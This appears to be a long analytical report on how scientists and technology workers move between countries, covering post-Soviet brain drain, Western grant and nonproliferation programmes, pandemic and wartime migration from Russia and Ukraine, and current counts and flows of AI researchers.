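Emigrating scientists' fields changed with foreign demand. In 1992 and 1993, the typical emigrant was a male theorist between 31 and 45 with a doctorate and many publications. Physicists and mathematicians made up more than half the total. They needed little equipment, and their papers were already known abroad. By the middle of the decade, American universities had filled many mathematics posts with earlier arrivals, so they wanted fewer physicists and mathematicians, and biologists and programmers were leaving instead.

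Contacts helped scientists leave, as they had helped German academics in the 1930s. Most of the first to leave were already well known abroad. Later, Western scientists visiting Russian laboratories looked for future postdoctoral researchers among the graduate students they met. Older Russian colleagues often encouraged the students to go. In one survey, half of the older scientists thought young scientists should work abroad for a time, and only 21% thought they should try to make a career in Russia. Ganguli expected Muscovites to find emigration easier than other Russians did, because they knew more foreigners and lived near the embassies and the main international airport.

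The departures left Russian science short of people in mid-career. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24% to 18%. In *Scientific Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation*, Ganguli also finds that regions and fields with more emigration later produced fewer PhDs. Waldinger's work on German departments suggests a possible reason, but the Russian link is weaker evidence that emigration caused the drop, since a field with poor prospects would lose both professors and students.

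### Israel and the United States

Israel took scientists in as part of a mass immigration and then looked for jobs for them. Nearly 400,000 people came from the former Soviet Union between 1989 and October 1992. More than 70,000 of them were scientists, physicians, engineers or technicians, according to Garelick's *Making Room*. No university system of Israel's size could employ so many. The newcomers' expertise was concentrated in a few disciplines, and according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines Immigrant Influx Poses a Challenge for Israeli Universities, Institutes*, universities had to raise millions of dollars privately for laboratories, classrooms and dormitories.

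The Israeli government paid much of the cost of employing the immigrant scientists. Its Shapira, Giladi and Kamea schemes supported thousands of them at universities over two decades, according to *Evaluating Performances and Contributions Made by Immigrant Scientists* by Shitzer, Asotsky and colleagues. Most did not become professors. At the Technion, Israel's main technical university, 17 joined the faculty by the end of the 1990s and 550 worked in laboratories. Yuli Edelstein, the minister for immigrant absorption, told Stone (1999), in *Israel Hits Rich Seam in Ex-Soviet Immigrants*, that Israel was getting professors "for the price of a plane ticket" who would have cost $1 million each to train. His ministry had spent $30 million on immigrant scientists the year before. Edelstein's comparison leaves out the immigrants who never found scientific work.

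The United States selected its immigrants individually, usually after an American employer had decided to hire them. Israel and Germany together had taken about 80% of the early emigrants, and some of these later moved to the United States because they wanted better conditions for research.

The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, which became law on 24 October that year, eased US immigration rules for scientists and engineers from the former Soviet republics with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. They could apply for permanent residence without a job offer, and the Attorney General could class them as people of "exceptional ability" even if they had no advanced degree. The job-offer waiver mattered because the lack of a job had kept many refugee scholars out in the 1930s. But the special classification was available to only 750 scientists,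 not counting their families, and it lapsed after four years. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (1997) issued its final rule implementing the Act about four months after the classification lapsed. In 2002 Congress revived the classification for another four years and raised the limit to 950.

The Act helped deny Soviet weapons expertise to other countries, since a weapons designer living in America could not easily work for Iran. In the same years, the United States also paid weapons designers to stay in Russia. Both policies had the same aim, because American officials cared more about keeping the designers out of other countries than about whether they lived in America or Russia.

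### Paying scientists to stay

Russia's banking system could not handle the first foreign aid, so visiting scientists carried in cash and handed it out at conferences. The American Physical Society eventually gave $1.3 million in 2,600 small grants.

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to create the International Science Foundation. Its first programme gave $500 to any active basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who applied and had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988. Applicants had to state that they would spend most of 1993 on research and that in 1992 they had neither worked abroad for more than three months nor earned more than $1,000, but nobody checked afterwards. The foundation used such a simple rule because Soros wanted the money distributed quickly, and it paid the grants within four months of announcing them. It also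 gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams with especially strong leaders.

By 1994 the foundation's money equalled about an eighth of what Russia spent on basic research. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main research fund, estimated in 1995 that foreigners were financing about half of Russian basic science. Dezhina and Graham put the foundation's total support for basic research at about $130 million, while Ganguli cites a reported figure of more than $250 million for all nine of its programmes.

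Governments were more concerned with weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme, which began with a 1991 American law, mainly paid for work on the weapons themselves. The Defense Department used it to help Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan transport, store and dismantle them (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The State Department managed American support for the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and a similar centre in Kyiv, which gave weapons scientists research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge. The Moscow centre did not start work until 1994.

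### What $500 did

Ganguli used the three-paper rule to measure the effect of the Soros grants. Suppose two Moscow physicists each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper, which came out in 1988 for one physicist and 1987 for the other. Only the physicist with the 1988 paper qualified. Scientists on either side of this line had similar careers and publication records before 1993, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

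*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), the published version of the study, covers a programme that reached more than 28,000 scientists. Ganguli finds that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff for qualifying and kept more of them in science, with effects that lasted for years. In the 2011 draft, scientists who just missed qualifying published an average of 1.7 papers between 1994 and 1997, and a grant added 1.9. From 1998 to 2002 they averaged 1.9 papers, and a grant added 2.9. About half of them were still publishing in those later years, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper.

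The single payment still mattered nine years later. Ganguli suggests that it carried people through the worst months, so that they kept their place in a research community until conditions improved. It may also have led recipients to expect more foreign money, which some of them did receive. The long-term gains came almost entirely from scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer other sources of income.

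The grants clearly helped, but these estimates of how much are less precise than they look. Many eligible scientists did not apply, and the original applications no longer exist, so Ganguli had to work out who qualified from a database of journal articles. In her data, crossing the eligibility threshold raised a scientist's chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect of receiving the money, she had to multiply the difference between the two groups by more than six, which multiplies any error too. In a simpler comparison that counts everyone who qualified, whether or not they took the money, those who qualified published about 20% more a year than those who did not.

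The grants' effect on emigration is much less certain, since the money could help scientists support their families at home or pay for a move abroad. Ganguli found no significant effect across the whole sample, but estimated that grants cut emigration by 32 percentage points among Muscovites who kept publishing. That estimate is hard to believe because it implies that at least 32% of these scientists would have left without a grant, while only about 9% of active Soviet mathematicians emigrated. The team grants seem to have helped research group leaders leave, perhaps by keeping them productive enough to attract foreign offers.

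In 1995 almost a quarter of the recipients surveyed thought the foundation's programmes prevented brain drain. By 1998 nearly all thought the foundation could only delay departures, because its grants lasted two years at most and were too small to buy expensive equipment.

### The missile engineers of Miass

Western governments worried most about weapons designers, few of whom could have shown three papers in open journals. In 1994 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of hardship and low morale among people with access to vital weapons information. It also thought the West might have only marginal influence over the general course of events.

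The best-documented attempt to recruit Soviet weapons scientists began in February 1992 in Miass, a town in the Urals where the Makeyev Design Bureau developed submarine-launched missiles. According to press reports collected in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov offered its engineers $1,500 to $4,000 a month to work abroad. One month at the lower rate equaled almost five years of the average Russian wage. In August ten engineers flew to North Korea to see whether the offer was genuine. On 15 October police stopped 32 more at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and in early November they stopped a second group, which brought the total to 64.

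The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then let them go home. Russia threatened to suspend diplomatic relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists. That November Russia expelled a North Korean general, a counsellor at the embassy in Moscow, for organising the recruitment.

The engineers may not have thought they were being disloyal, because Rubtsov, who was working for North Korea, claimed to represent the Russian government. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* quotes a security official as saying that Rubtsov approached officials in Miass openly, and that they were interested because the bureau was short of money. The case therefore shows that poorly paid engineers would go to North Korea when they believed Moscow approved, but not that they would defy Moscow to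 do so. It also shows that a government unable to pay its engineers properly could still stop them at an airport. No grant programme played any part, since Soros's foundation did not pay its first grants until 1993.

It is unclear whether the police stopped everyone. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* says that American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the Makeyev scientists had reached North Korea and given advice. It adds that the Musudan missile, which North Korea tested successfully in 2016, appears to use the engine of the R-27, a Soviet missile designed by Makeyev. But North Korea could have obtained drawings or engines without the designers. Other reports are even weaker, including one that police stopped 36 nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea from Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no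 scheduled flights to that country.

Elsewhere the evidence is limited to a few individual cases. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that he received no answer. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated, but nobody knows how many went to countries suspected of wanting such weapons.

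The most serious case may be Vyacheslav Danilenko, who worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002 after decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. In *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program*, Albright, Brannan and colleagues link him to a foreign expert who, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, probably helped Iran develop a detonation system. According to Dawn, Danilenko told a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist and was not behind the Iranian programme.

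Scientists could pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that by the late 1990s the danger came increasingly from training foreigners at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Airport police cannot prevent this kind of teaching, and they would find it even harder to stop an AI researcher from giving advice by video call.

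### Did the programmes prevent proliferation?

For about a decade, Western governments paid for these programmes without good evidence that they worked. To gather some, Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The survey named North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria.

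Half the scientists had received Western grants. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's account of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of these recipients would consider moving to one of the four countries, compared with 25% of the other scientists. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to move than those with Russian grants. Women, older scientists and people in or near Moscow were less willing than others. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing than the rest.

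Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole gap, they cut the number of willing scientists by half. But Western donors did not hand out grants at random. Scientists who sought out American partners and were chosen by them may always have preferred the West to Iran. People who had applied and failed would be a better comparison, but the 25% figure combines them with the larger number who had never applied. The State Department's science centre programme also paid for the survey that was meant to evaluate it. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they could not question nuclear weapons designers.

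Being willing to consider a job also doesn't mean a scientist would take it. Everyone in the survey had lived in Russia for more than ten years after the collapse, including the years when pay was worst. If a fifth of Russian scientists had been seriously tempted in 1992, there would probably be more known cases than a few dozen engineers and a handful of individuals, even allowing for secrecy. Most scientists who wanted to leave had better places to go, such as Germany, Israel and the United States, and most who needed money could earn it at home outside science. Domaradskij's unanswered letter suggests that there were also fewer buyers for their expertise than Western officials feared.

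Few scientists would probably have gone even without Western grants. The grants were still cheap insurance against those few departures, because a weapons programme may need only one or two people with the right experience, and nobody could tell in advance who they would be. However, the Russian police had the clearest success in preventing departures, at Sheremetyevo airport.

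## Closed borders in the pandemic and flight from the war in Ukraine

The missile engineers of Miass had to board a plane to take a job abroad, but by 2020 a programmer could do most jobs from anywhere with a good internet connection, and many scientists could do at least part of theirs. The COVID-19 border closures and the war in Ukraine both affected people who could keep working wherever they ended up.

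### How movement stopped in 2020

In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had been in China in the previous two weeks, and in March China restricted arrivals, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). China's rule shut out most foreigners, including those with valid visas and residence permits, so foreign academics who worked in China but were abroad at the time could not return to their jobs.

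Australia barred travellers from China on 1 February 2020, a few weeks before its academic year began. More than half of its Chinese students were outside Australia at the time, and some spent two weeks in a third country, such as Thailand, so that they could enter. On 20 March Australia closed its borders to nearly all foreigners, and five days later it barred its own citizens from leaving without permission.

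American embassies and consulates suspended routine visa services on 20 March. This stopped people who were not subject to any entry ban. A student in Kenya, for example, could not get the interview required for a visa.

Online teaching allowed existing students to stay enrolled, but governments also used it as a reason to refuse entry to new ones. In July the US immigration authorities announced that foreign students would have to leave if all their courses were online. Harvard and MIT sued, and the government withdrew the rule eight days after announcing it. New students whose courses were entirely online still could not enter.

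On 22 June 2020 President Trump suspended several kinds of work visa. The proclamation's full title refers to people "Who Present a Risk to the United States Labor Market" (Federal Register, *Suspension of Entry of Immigrants and Nonimmigrants*, 2020), so the stated aim was to protect jobs rather than to stop infection. According to the human resources association SHRM (2020), the order froze new H-1B visas, which employers use for graduates in specialised jobs, and L-1 visas, which multinationals use to transfer managers and executives. It exempted people who were already in the country or had a visa. The immigration lawyers' association AILA also lists an exemption for cases where officials judged a person's entry to be in the national interest.

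A computer scientist finishing a doctorate at Stanford could therefore still take a job in California, while an equally good one in Bangalore could not. The ban was due to end on 31 December, but Trump extended it to March 2021, when President Biden let it lapse.

### What the visa ban cost employers

Bahar, Choudhury and Glennon (2020), in *An Executive Order Worth $100 Billion*, used share prices to estimate what the order cost large American companies. For each of 471 firms, they used 2019 data to work out how its shares normally moved with the stock market, then compared this with how they moved around 22 June 2020. The shares did about 0.45% worse than expected, and the gap lasted at least ten days. Together the firms were worth $22.7 trillion, so they put the loss at about $100 billion.

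That total is doubtful because the losses were measured against the S&P 500, an index made up largely of the same companies, and such a group cannot lose much relative to itself. The average could still fall because it gave a mid-sized retailer as much weight as Apple, but then it makes little sense to apply that average to the firms' combined value, where Apple counts for far more. The total would also miss any loss that the order caused across the whole market.

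A comparison between firms within the sample is more convincing, because they all faced the same news about the pandemic that week. Bahar and colleagues separated the 295 firms whose requests for foreign workers had at least kept pace with their workforce since 2016 from the 176 whose requests had not. The first group lost 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more, or nearly twice as much as the second. When the researchers repeated the comparison for every trading day from January to mid-June, they found no significant difference on about 93% of days, which is close to what chance would produce.

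Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of tighter immigration rules in general. Bahar and colleagues also claim only a short-run effect, because firms can adjust by moving the work abroad. Evidence from an earlier restriction suggests that they do. After the United States cut the annual H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 for 2004, firms that depended on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than less dependent firms did, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary of work by Britta Glennon, who co-wrote the share-price study.

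The 2004 cap was meant to last, so it was worth opening an office abroad to get around it. The 2020 ban was due to expire in six months, which gave firms much less reason to do that. They also had less need to, because by then they could put a stranded recruit on the payroll of an existing subsidiary and let the recruit work from home. AI firms could do the same for a researcher stuck abroad if they were willing to let that person connect to their most valuable models from outside the country.

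### What came back when borders reopened

Most of the flow into the United States recovered within two years. The State Department issued about 188,000 H-1B visas in the 2019 fiscal year, 125,000 in 2020 and 62,000 in 2021, then 206,000 in 2022. The number of new foreign students fell by 46%, from 268,000 in 2019–20 to 146,000 in 2020–21, and was back to 262,000 a year later. Many had waited, and about one in five of the foreign students enrolled at American institutions in autumn 2020 were taking their courses online from abroad. Australia lost more migrants than it gained in 2020–21 but had record net immigration two years later.

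Movement between America and China did not recover in the same way. China kept its quarantine rules until January 2023, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that in late 2025 daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number. The number of American students going to China fell from almost 12,000 in 2018–19 to fewer than 500 in 2022–23, although by then students were going to most other countries again.

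The pandemic was only part of the cause. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe visa delays from 2018 onwards, American prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed, and better AI jobs in China. They find that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working in America in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Closing a border seems to have a more lasting effect on people who have not yet moved than on those who have, because a student who starts a doctorate in Beijing is unlikely to start again in Boston when the border reopens.

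Governments also kept the legal powers they had used to close borders. In September 2025 the United States used the same power over entry to impose a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B hires.

### Developers who left Russia

Russian technology workers began leaving within days of the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Some opposed the war, and many feared that Russia would close its borders or conscript them. Sanctions also made it hard to work for Western clients, and in March Visa and Mastercard stopped Russian-issued cards from working abroad. A second large wave began on 21 September, when President Putin ordered a partial mobilisation. The government soon exempted many IT specialists from the call-up, but by then people were queuing at the Georgian and Kazakh borders.

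The economist Johannes Wachs counted some of them at the time using GitHub, the largest website for collaborating on open-source software, which lets users state where they live. A team that included Wachs had recorded the locations of very active developers in February 2021. For *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2022), he looked up about 45,000 of the eastern European profiles again in June and November 2022.

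| Where developers lived in February 2021 | Developers | New country by June 2022 | New country by November 2022 | No valid location by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Ten other countries in the region | 19,808 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

By November, Russian developers were four times as likely as those in the comparison countries to list a new country. Two-thirds of the moves had shown up by June, well before mobilisation. Some of these moves may have happened before the war, since the first record was a year old when the war began. Belarus had the highest rate, partly because people had been leaving since the government crushed protests over the 2020 election.

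The developers who removed their location are the largest uncertainty. Some had probably left and not settled anywhere, while others had stayed and did not want foreign clients to know. A few who listed a new country may have lied for the same reason. Wachs estimates that between 11% and 30% of active developers left Russia and Belarus. In December 2022, the Russian government estimated that up to 10% of the country's IT specialists had left. The minister for digital development said that about 80% of those who had left still worked for Russian companies.

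The developers who left had been more active, averaging 418 code contributions in 2019 and 2020, compared with 301 for those who still listed Russia as their location. They also had more collaborators inside Russia, 3.6 on average compared with 1.4. Active users probably also keep their profiles up to date, which would exaggerate the gap. It is harder to explain the difference in foreign contacts this way. Before the war, 43% of the leavers had worked on a project with someone in another country, compared with 24% of the stayers. Of those who left, 11.5% moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with the 0.4% expected if destinations were randomly shuffled. Wachs compares this with the role former colleagues played in helping academics escape Nazi Germany.

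The United States received the largest share of the Russians, 12%, followed by Germany with 9% and Georgia, the Netherlands, Armenia, Cyprus, Turkey and Serbia with 5% to 7% each. Several of these countries let Russians enter without a visa, so people could move before finding work. Richer countries were making entry harder. The European Union ended its simplified visa procedure for Russians in September 2022. That spring, President Biden had asked Congress to let Russians with advanced scientific degrees apply for American visas without an employer, much as the 1992 Act had done for Soviet scientists, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

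Small countries therefore received far more developers than they had planned for. Arrivals from Russia and Belarus increased the number of active GitHub developers by 94% in Georgia, 73% in Montenegro, 60% in Cyprus and 42% in Armenia. The numbers of people were small, though. Georgia's increase was 169 people, too few to show what happened to its software industry as a whole, and many of the newcomers kept working for employers elsewhere.

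GitHub profiles do not identify AI researchers, and a frontier researcher whose code is secret might hardly appear there. The profiles also cannot show who came back after November 2022. Some Russians returned because their money or residence permits ran out, and others because they could not find comparable work. In mid-2024 the independent Russian outlet The Bell counted at least 650,000 people of all occupations who had left since the invasion and were still abroad. Most estimates of the total who left are between 800,000 and a million, so a large minority may have gone home.

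### Yandex and Nebius

Part of Yandex, Russia's leading technology company, also left. Yandex ran the country's main search engine, its largest taxi service and some of its best AI research, but its parent company was Dutch and its shares traded on Nasdaq. Nasdaq halted trading in the shares on 28 February 2022. In June the European Union imposed sanctions on Arkady Volozh, the co-founder and chief executive, who lived in Israel, and he resigned. He called the invasion "barbaric" in August 2023, and the EU lifted the sanctions the following March.

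The split took more than two years because the Russian government had to approve it. Russian rules required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at no more than half the market value. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion in cash and shares. The buyers got the Yandex name, more than 95% of the revenue and about 95% of the staff. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, some smaller businesses, including self-driving cars and data labelling, and about 1,300 people, many of them engineers who had left Russia.

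It renamed itself Nebius and began renting out Nvidia chips for AI work. Trading in its shares resumed in October 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy computing capacity from it for $17.4 billion over about five years.

Nebius is the closest recent case to an AI laboratory escaping from a country in trouble, and it shows how much such a move can depend on arrangements made in advance. The engineers had a foreign employer that could keep paying them and a working data centre outside Russia. Because they moved together, they also kept some of the kind of shared know-how that twenty British alumni of Los Alamos could not take home. Those who stayed with the Russian company could no longer legally buy the most advanced American chips, while Nebius could order them by the thousand. Its success therefore reflects access to chips and capital as well as its engineers' skill.

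Russia still kept most of the company. The government could not easily stop individual programmers from flying to Yerevan, but it could set the terms for selling a business with Russian customers and buildings.

### Ukraine, where most men could not leave

Ukrainian developers were in far more danger than Russian ones, but fewer of them moved abroad. Only 4.2% listed a new country by November 2022, not much more than in countries at peace. From the evening of 24 February, Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, and men make up around 90% of open-source developers. Wachs adds that many developers may have wanted to stay and help defend the country.

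Estimates of how many Ukrainian scientists left vary widely. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, followed 535 of the most published researchers at the country's top 100 institutions and found that 5.4% had listed a foreign affiliation on a paper by 2023. The education ministry estimated that about 10% of all researchers had left, and a survey in early 2023 put the share at 18.9%. Counts based on publications miss people who have not yet published from their new post, while surveys may attract those who have most to report. Hladchenko (2026), in *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility*, cites a later government count of 5,542 scholars abroad, or 6.3%. Another 4,887 had moved within Ukraine, 1,518 had joined the army, and 146 had been killed.

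The exit ban affected who left. About three-quarters of the emigrants in the 2023 survey were women. But in Ganguli and Waldinger's elite sample, women were slightly less likely than men to have a foreign affiliation. Eminent men may have found it easier to get around the ban, or some may have taken up foreign posts without moving. Hladchenko finds that physical scientists and engineers made up more than half of the university scholars who moved abroad in 2020–21, but only 39% in 2022–23. She suggests that the ban may be one reason, since most people in those fields are men. An AI laboratory would lose fewer people under a similar rule than a typical university, because its technical staff are also mostly men.

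Hladchenko used publication records, which she partly checked by hand, to count 618 scholars who moved abroad in 2020–21 and 782 in 2022–23. Russia was the leading destination for those from the National Academy of Sciences before the invasion, but afterwards it came fourth, behind Germany, China and Poland. University scholars went mostly to Poland and Germany. Hladchenko cites earlier interviews with Ukrainians in Poland, many of whom said they had chosen the country to stay close to relatives at home and already had Polish colleagues.

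*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), a newer study, reports much larger numbers, with more than 1,600 Ukrainian and 5,500 Russian scholars leaving permanently in 2023 alone. These figures are hard to interpret. Ding's stated definition counts people as departed only if they published nothing from their home country from 2014 onwards, which would leave out a physicist who worked in Kyiv until 2022 and then fled. Someone who left in 2023 could also have gone home in 2024, after the data end.

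In August 2025 Ukraine relaxed its ban to allow men aged 18 to 22 to leave. Polish border guards recorded almost 100,000 entries by men of that age in the next two months, compared with about 45,000 in the first eight months of the year. Some of these were short visits, but the increase suggests that the ban had kept many people from leaving. In November 2026 men aged 23 and over still needed specific legal grounds to cross the border, and a deferment from military service was not always enough, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Отсрочка не гарантирует выезд в ноябре* (2026).

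Not all the scientists who were kept in Ukraine went on working. Ukrainian researchers published about 10% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021, even though much of the work published in 2022 must have been finished before the invasion. Ganguli and Waldinger found war damage at 22 of the country's top 100 universities, but output fell no faster there than at the others. They conclude that the loss and disruption of people did more harm than the loss of buildings, as Waldinger found in his German study. One year of data is too little to be sure, because a laboratory that burned down in March 2022 might still have had a year's worth of papers awaiting publication.

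Many scientists who went abroad kept working remotely for their Ukrainian institutions, and foreign universities began to offer fellowships that researchers could hold without leaving Ukraine. Hladchenko found that more National Academy researchers came to hold both a Ukrainian and a foreign affiliation than moved outright, perhaps because they had no teaching duties that kept them with one employer. Ukraine's exports of IT services even rose in 2022, to about $7.3 billion, before slipping the next year.

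### When the power and the network fail

This remote work needed electricity and an internet connection, which the pandemic hardly threatened. A student shut out of Sydney could attend lectures from Wuhan. The war in Ukraine threatened both. Russian attacks had reportedly damaged 40% of the country's energy system by January 2023, and Ganguli and Waldinger mention that power cuts interrupted computers and experiments. Offices kept working through the blackouts with generators and satellite internet terminals, nearly all of which came from abroad.

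Ukraine also moved government data abroad. A week before the invasion, its parliament changed the law so that the government could store its records on foreign servers, and Amazon then sent in portable storage devices to copy them. The copies were small enough to carry out in a suitcase, while most of the men who maintained the records were unable to leave the country. But the copies were useful only because data centres elsewhere in Europe were running normally.

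People who left also depended on other countries being undamaged. A Russian developer could fly to Yerevan, open a bank account and be back at work within a week because Armenia had power, flights and working banks, and because clients in other countries could still pay. After a nuclear exchange or a war between great powers, the likely destinations might be short of all of these, and their governments might close their borders to save food or fuel. A severe pandemic could cause similar shortages even with infrastructure intact, if too few people were well enough to run the power stations.

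Losing network access would hamper frontier AI researchers more than most programmers, who can do a lot of work on a laptop without connecting to a data centre.

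## Where AI researchers work now and how they move

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, counts about 220,000 AI researchers and developers in the United States. Another count finds about 14,000. The AI Index ranks India second with about 50,000, followed by Germany with 49,000, Britain with 34,000, Canada with 31,000 and France with 19,000. China is not ranked because the data do not cover it.

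### Who gets counted

The AI Index took its figures from Zeki, a firm that searches the open web for people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. According to Stanford HAI's methods appendix, Zeki has found 658,000 of them outside China. Most would not count as scientists at a university. About 42% of those in the United States and under 19% of those in India have a PhD.

Zeki's coverage also looks uneven across the countries it includes. It counts fewer people in Japan (6,280) than in Singapore (6,610), although Japan has about twenty times the population. Researchers without a public profile in English are probably easy to miss.

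The AI Index's data leave out China, so they do not support its claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that China has more of these researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

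Damien Ma and Binyi Yang study a narrower group in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They traced 10,280 researchers, roughly 40% of those with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, inventors and developers (Zeki, 2025) | 220,520 | not covered |
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | 14,000 | 51,000 |
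| NeurIPS 2025 authors in the Carnegie sample | about 3,500 | about 4,200 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 (AI Index) | 50 | 30 |

In 2022 the United States still led the Carnegie measure by 46% to 27%. Its share had fallen to 34% by 2025, but this doesn't mean that researchers left, because NeurIPS accepted about twice as many papers that year as in 2022. The number of authors in America probably rose while China's rose much faster. We also learn little from conference papers about the leading AI companies, which publish less and less of their best work.

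### A few thousand frontier researchers

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the clearest view of how many people such work takes, because it names its authors. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers, only 31 of whom appear on all seven.

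Roughly a dozen organisations have trained models near the frontier. If each has between 300 and 800 people in comparable jobs, there are about 4,000 to 10,000 frontier researchers worldwide. If each also has a core team the size of DeepSeek's, fewer than 400 people worldwide have worked on the same company's models from early on until now. These numbers are only a guess at the scale. Google's Gemini papers, for example, list more than a thousand contributors, but many of them may have supplied only data, testing or a single tool.

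Most of these people work in a few places. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are about an hour's drive away. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in Beijing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou. Smaller groups work in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Seattle, Paris, Toronto and Seoul.

Academic research has a similar geography. Peking and Tsinghua universities, both in Beijing, lead Carnegie's ranking of where elite researchers work, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

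### Has migration to the United States collapsed?

The net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States (arrivals minus departures) averaged 26 people a month in 2025, or about 312 over the year, compared with about 3,900 at the peak in 2022. The chart showing this net flow is the basis for Stanford HAI's headline that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers are moving to the United States than in 2017, after a fall of 80% in the last year alone. The headline therefore describes a fall in net flow as a fall in arrivals.

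A net flow can fall steeply when arrivals change only moderately. The percentages imply a net gain of about 1,560 people in 2024. If 5,000 people had arrived that year and 3,440 had left, a one-quarter drop in arrivals alone would cut the net gain by 80%. The AI Index does not publish arrivals and departures separately, so its data don't show which changed.

Data for the latest year are also the least complete, because people often wait months before adding a new job to an online profile. Until they do, Zeki counts them in their last known country, which pulls every country's net flow towards zero. India's net loss also shrank sharply, to about 200 people in 2025. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Indian researchers are beginning to stay at home. That may be true, but late profile updates would also make the loss look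 smaller.

The 21 countries' gains and losses in 2025 add up to a net gain of only four people. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the data included migration from the rest of the world, so Zeki seems to record mainly moves among those 21 countries. If so, a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco may not count as an arrival.

BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) points to a much smaller decline. BCG uses a very loose definition, counting anyone with a degree and at least one AI skill, including data science. By that measure, 315,000 people with AI skills moved between countries in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024. About a quarter went to the United States, far more than to any other country. BCG also finds that the US share of movers did not grow in AI in 2025, although it did in other technical fields, so the number of AI arrivals there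 probably also fell by about 12%.

The United States was probably still gaining AI researchers in 2025, but more slowly than a few years earlier. The 89% figure is too unreliable to show how much the gain had slowed.

### Who stays and who goes back

Sheehan and Zhuang studied 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. After six years, 87 were still at American institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Of the other 13, ten had moved to China and three to other countries.

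With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. The study also doesn't cover people who arrived after 2019. Everyone in it was already doing research at an American institution by then, though some were still in training.

The ten who went to China were a small but influential group. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and started Moonshot AI. Many American start-ups now use its Kimi models.

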